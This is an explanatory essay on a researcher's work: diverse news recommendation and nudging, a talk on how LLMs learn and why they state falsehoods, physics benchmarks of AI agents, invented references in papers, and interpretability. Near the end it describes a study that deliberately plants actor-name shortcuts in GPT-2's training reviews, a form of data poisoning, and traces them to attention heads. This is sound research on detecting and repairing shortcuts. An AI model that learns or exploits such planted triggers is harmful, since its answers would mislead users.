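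They chose the deliberative theory of democracy, in which citizens need to meet conflicting views and discuss them. For that purpose, stance detection (finding whether a text is for or against something) and argument mining (finding claims and the reasons for them) are more useful than measuring sentiment alone or sorting articles into left and right. Someone who complains about a shortage of face masks may strongly support wearing them, and many opinions in a public debate don't belong to a party. But researchers had mostly developed stance detection and argument mining on tweets and debating sites, where people state their opinions openly. A news article may report several views and express its own only indirectly.

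A different theory could lead to a different system. The deliberative theory favours calm, rational debate, while the agonistic theory, which the second paper describes, also values civil clashes between opposing beliefs and emotions. A program that ranked angry opinion pieces lower would fit the deliberative theory but work against the agonistic one. Computer scientists have no special expertise in choosing between them, so Reuver and colleagues want social scientists and humanities scholars involved in every step, from defining the task to judging the result. They cite Fokkens's 2018 study of Muslim stereotyping as an example of communication experts helping to define the task.

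A good score on each task would not show that the whole system helps democracy. The authors suggest following readers over a long period to see what they learn about issues and opposing views. The fragmentation measure that Fokkens later tested with Polimeno and others covers only a small part of this.

A recommender also can't balance viewpoints that it fails to detect, and stance detection can be unreliable. In a preregistered study, Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) trained RoBERTa models to detect stance using small samples from seven datasets. Training on more topics did not improve performance, and several other choices helped on some datasets but not on others. Newer models may be more reliable.

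### Can a site nudge readers without manipulating them?

Readers can also ignore the diverse articles they are offered. *Are we human, or are we users?* (Reuver, Mattis and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes nudging, which means arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick one while the others stay available. The usual example is a cafeteria that puts fruit within easy reach. Fokkens was one of the paper's ten authors, who also included specialists in ethics and communication science.

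Their central idea is a "latitude of diversity", the range of views that a particular reader will accept. A language model can represent articles and readers as points in a mathematical space, where a greater distance means a greater difference in content. Suppose a reader accepts articles up to a distance of 0.35, and three articles lie at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from her. A system that maximises clicks would probably recommend the first, and one that maximises diversity would recommend the third. Under their proposal, the system would recommend the second, which is near the edge of what she accepts. They cite research in which people exposed to opposing views became more firmly attached to their own, so an extremist might get an article slightly more moderate than his usual reading. They had not built such a system, and measuring anyone's latitude would be difficult because it can change with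 the topic and the situation.

One objection is that designers would impose their own idea of a good citizen. The authors accept much of this. They write that a site would have to collect more data about its readers, which gives it more power over them, and that it could use the same profiles for commercial or political ends. They also admit that their proposal subtly steers people towards what is important for society. They answer that the way a site steers people matters. If it is open about its goal and methods, readers can consider this when deciding whether and how to use it. But they add that online nudges are seldom fully transparent, so doubts about readers' autonomy remain.

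Openness answers the charge of secret manipulation better than it answers the question of who chose the goal. Any ranking steers readers, including one based on clicks, so a site can't avoid choosing a goal by keeping its current ranking. It could let readers set how wide a range of views they see, but the authors worry that this would defeat the purpose, because people might use the setting to avoid views they dislike. Without such a setting, experts and publishers would choose the goal, and readers could mostly just accept it or leave. The authors also leave open which views a site should never recommend, such as those that incite violence.

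Fokkens has since worked on engagement more directly. In *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets*, Gopalakrishna Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B rewrite Dutch news tweets in a formal, casual or factual style. They compared 18 combinations of models and instructions, and scored the rewrites on overlap with a reference text, similarity of meaning and predicted engagement. GPT-4's rewrites had the highest predicted engagement in all three styles when it was given a persona and feedback on its earlier predicted scores.

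This doesn't have to conflict with the 2021 papers. They object to selecting articles only for clicks, whereas the 2025 experiment changes the wording of a tweet about existing news. Reuver and her co-authors also want readers to engage with diverse articles, and better wording could help. A publisher could also use it to get more clicks on whatever sells. The abstract of the 2025 paper encourages further work on rewriting headlines without discussing this risk, though abstracts rarely have room for such questions. The abstract reports engagement predicted by a model, which is weaker evidence than real readers' behaviour.

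## What does she tell students and researchers about large language models?

In the slides for her 27 November 2025 talk, *The ins-and-outs of Large Language Models*, Fokkens explains how an LLM learns, why its answers can be false, and how researchers can stay in control when they use one.

The 35-minute talk opened a workshop at the VU for researchers in the humanities and social sciences. SSHOC-NL, a project that builds digital infrastructure for both fields, says in its introduction to the day, *Methodological reflections and practical applications of LLMs*, that it wants to train researchers to judge whether a result is reliable enough for its purpose. The morning session required no prior knowledge, according to CLARIAH's *Workshop*, so the explanations had to be simple.

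Fokkens writes on the opening slide that she largely based the talk on earlier presentations by Jelle Zuidema. Zuidema is an associate professor who advocates a measured discussion of LLMs, according to the University of Amsterdam's *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?*. Fokkens also credits eight other colleagues, including Malvina Nissim, Felienne Hermans and Anna Rogers, and takes responsibility for any errors. The slides are good evidence of what she chose to teach, but some of the arguments and phrases may come from someone else.

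### How an LLM learns

Fokkens traces the idea of predicting the next word to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Her example is "It's hot. Open the ...". The model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next word, "door", and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next word. If the model gave "door" a probability of 10%, the error is 2.30. If it gave "door" 40%, the error is 0.92. "Window" would have made just as much sense, but the probability the model gave it doesn't lower the error, because the text happened to continue with "door".

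Fokkens lists four breakthroughs that turned this idea into today's chatbots. One is scale. According to her slides, a lifetime of words is about 100 million, and GPT-3's training set is about 300 billion, or 3,000 lifetimes. Another is the transformer, a type of neural network that uses components called attention heads to pass information between words. When the model fills the gap in "The journalist talked to Sara about ... book", a head can give "Sara" a high score as the person the gap refers to, which makes "her" more likely.

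Prompting came next, when people found they could teach a model something within the text they gave it. When a user told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister who started doing farduddles during a game of tag. Finally, developers trained models on human-written conversations, on instructions such as "summarize" or "translate", and on people's feedback about the answers.

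### Truth as a by-product

Fokkens describes a large language model as a very good predictor of plausible text, which developers have also trained to give pleasant and constructive answers and to avoid certain harmful ones. She writes that it is "not designed to reason" or to have a sense of truth, and on a later slide she calls truth "a by product". The challenge, she writes, is that the model looks as if it can reason and has a sense of truth.

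In the training steps she describes, the model reduces its error by predicting the wrong year for a treaty if that is what a web page gives. It often predicts true statements because more texts repeat them, but the training program never checks whether a sentence is true. Human feedback doesn't fully solve this, because someone who doesn't know the year may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure".

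People usually call such errors hallucinations. Fokkens suggests "bullshit" instead, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in *On Bullshit*. A liar wants to hide the truth, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Her examples are unprepared students, politicians and marketers. "Hallucination" suggests that a model normally sees the facts and sometimes malfunctions. On Fokkens's account, a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so readers can't rely on a confident tone. Frankfurt was describing a human attitude, but her argument about training works even if a model has no attitudes.

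She doubts that two common remedies remove the problem. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for documents and an LLM summarizes them. A slide with Anna Rogers's name on it says this "doesn't solve the problem" and cites the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "AI Search Has a Citation Problem". Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model can still misreport a document or attach a claim to the wrong one. The other remedy is the "reasoning" model, which breaks a question into smaller parts. Fokkens puts the word in quotation marks, and the slide suggests she thinks these models rely on the same kind of prediction.

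### Can a by-product be reliable?

The argument is sound as a warning about how LLMs learn, but weaker as a claim about what they can do. Fokkens writes in her slides that people credit LLMs with far more knowledge, intelligence and sentience than is appropriate, but also that there is "much solid evidence" that models have learned linguistic rules and compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. LLMs are very good at grammar, even though developers don't set out to teach it and models also learn it as a by-product of predicting words.

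Developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check, so truth is part of the training goal for those problems.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such models have come, using 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web search it still solved 46, although it wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once. They can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, but an unprepared student would still not get 49 out of 50.

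These problems had definite answers, which people find by adapting known methods. Humanities scholars rarely have such problems. Open-ended research is a closer comparison. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 56 open-ended research tasks that physicists had built from their own projects. An agent received a broad question and had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it needed correct results and a paper that met every requirement the task's author considered essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%.

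The physicists also read GPT-6 Astra's failed runs at a slightly lower setting. A lack of rigour played a part in 48% of them, poor intuition about what mattered in 34%, and weak use of the literature in 27%. Missing knowledge of physics was a much smaller problem. In one typical failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake.

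These results support Fokkens's concern that an answer can look well reasoned when it isn't, especially where nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. They don't show that LLMs can't reason. The original projects took about 270 days on average, and an agent that completes a quarter of such tasks within ten hours is impressive. When You and colleagues checked 168 runs by hand, they also found that their grading had wrongly failed nine. Chandra and colleagues, whose results are much more favourable to AI, still think that human experts have to choose the problems and set the direction. They base this view on their own experience and could not measure it.

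### References that do not exist

False references are a useful test of the by-product argument because they are easy to define. A reference can have a plausible title, real-looking authors and a suitable journal even though the cited work does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found at least 146,932 false ones in 2025 alone.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in invented references after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew the risk and checked every reference, but the journal's editor still found an invented one, he says in an interview with Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz and his team then screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of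 the affected papers.

Specialists in machine learning make the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained invented references that reviewers had missed. These papers were about 1% of those accepted.

These figures support Fokkens's warning, but they don't measure how often current models invent references. More people now write with LLMs, so the number of false references in print could rise even if each new model made fewer of them. The studies also can't show how many authors used a tool with retrieval. The problem is still small relative to the whole literature, since biomedical papers have dozens of references each and far fewer than one in a thousand of those references was invented. But the figures do show that authors, reviewers and editors often miss an error that anyone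 could find by looking up the reference, and a wrong interpretation of a historical source is much harder to spot.

### Staying in the driving seat

Truth is only one of the concerns in the talk. Fokkens also lists problems with how companies make LLMs:

- The training data raises questions of copyright and privacy and contains hateful text.
- The work can involve exploitation.
- Training has a carbon footprint.
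- Power becomes concentrated in a few hands.

The slides give no figures for these and don't specify who is exploited. In a well-known case, *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic.

One of her concerns about the product is that human feedback can't prevent all hate, plagiarism and privacy violations. Others are industrial-scale spam and disinformation, the energy needed to run the models, and disruption of the economy and education. She also lists research that addresses some of these problems, such as training with less data, detecting machine-written text and correcting facts inside a model.

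Her advice to researchers who use LLMs is "Make sure you are in the driving seat!" She recommends open models because they cost less, and people can download them from sites such as Hugging Face. She also recommends smaller models, which researchers can train for their own purposes and run on their own machines. Her 2026 chapter with Smith makes a related case for small models in text analysis. Running a model locally also helps anyone who works with interviews or medical records, because they don't have to send the data elsewhere.

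This advice addresses some of her concerns better than others. A university that runs its own model depends less on a few companies. But an open model can raise the same copyright questions as a closed one if its developers also trained it on text from the web, and it may be less capable. In the physics test with web search, the open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems, against GPT-6 Astra's 49. Open models don't always save money either. DeepSeek cost about $37 for the whole set, against $116 for GPT-6 Astra, but GLM would have cost $312 at standard prices. The difference in capability may not matter to a historian sorting letters by topic. For a difficult task, though, a researcher may have to choose between the most capable model and one she can inspect and keep.

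### How an actor's name can decide a film review

Fokkens and her colleagues have also investigated what happens inside a model when it gets something wrong. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) examines shortcuts, superficial cues that let a model give the right label for the wrong reason. For example, if an actor appears mostly in films that reviewers like, a model may learn to treat his name as praise.

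The team created such a shortcut on purpose. They trained GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to classify extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of a "good" actor if the review was positive or a "bad" actor if it was negative. The labels "good" and "bad" had nothing to do with the actors' abilities. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, testing each one with the original name, the "good" name and the "bad" name.

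| Type of review | Correct with original name | Correct with "good" actor | Correct with "bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points, and the model got every such review wrong when 1% of the training reviews contained shortcuts. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time.

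To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, each time replacing one component's activity with its activity from the neutral run. If the answer changed, that component contributed to the shortcut. The effect ran mainly through one attention head in a late layer, with smaller contributions from two others. Earlier parts of the model had linked the name to a sentiment, and these heads passed that information to the final answer. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model in effect made its decision before it had processed the whole review.

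They turned this into a method that traces the heads' output back to individual words. Researchers could use it to look for shortcuts that nobody has planted. Switching the heads off also reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, and hardly changed the results for reviews with their original names.

The experiment shows that an opaque model can become partly explainable and that an explanation can lead to a repair, but it covers only one kind of shortcut in a small, old model. When the researchers copied the activity of the components they had found into a review with a neutral name, they recreated 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews, so other parts of the model must also play a role. They warn that later heads can compensate for those they switch off, and that their method could mislead when a model gathers a whole sentence's meaning at its final full stop. This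 work also requires access to a model's internal workings, which is a good reason to prefer open models.

### Learning from the pitfalls

Fokkens wants students to discover such problems themselves. In the teaching statement on her VU Amsterdam profile, she writes that the best way to teach critical thinking is to let students experience the possibilities and pitfalls first-hand. Her assignments ask them to base a hypothesis on theory and test it with solid methods. She can then see what they have really understood, and they find out why they need certain knowledge. She considers this just as important for students who will work in companies as for future researchers.

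The statement doesn't mention LLMs, but the principle suits them well. A student who has heard that chatbots invent references may still trust a convincing one, as even Topaz did, but will probably be more careful after trying to find the article in a library. The 2025 workshop also had a practical session in the afternoon, where participants could train a tool to find names in historical texts, add training examples written by an LLM, and measure whether the tool improved.

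A University of Groningen course developed by other researchers takes a similar approach to ethics. Fokkens credits one of them, Malvina Nissim, in her slides. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes how students label the emotions in texts and discover how hard it is to agree. During one lecture, a student types out what people in the room are saying, and the class then discusses whether the transcript is data, who owns it and what the typist left out. In some years, students explained language technology to secondary school pupils as a final project. The course trains students to explain ethics to the public and treats it as a subject of its own, unlike Fokkens's statement, which concerns critical judgement within ordinary research methods.

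### Policy on AI

She says little about policy in her slides and teaching statement. She mentions "Regulations & standards" in the talk only as a topic of current research and doesn't say which rules she would support. She names disruption of education as a concern but doesn't propose a university policy, and she doesn't list catastrophic risks from AI among her concerns.

Some Dutch academics have drawn much stronger conclusions from a similar argument. Their *Open Letter* (2025) to Dutch universities describes AI models as "unconcerned with truth", calls for a ban on AI in student assignments and urges universities to resist AI in their own software. Fokkens was not one of the initiators, but Felienne Hermans, whose slides she also used, was. Using those slides doesn't mean Fokkens shares Hermans's views on a ban. In her talk, she advises researchers on how to use LLMs, which is compatible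 with strict rules for students but doesn't imply them.
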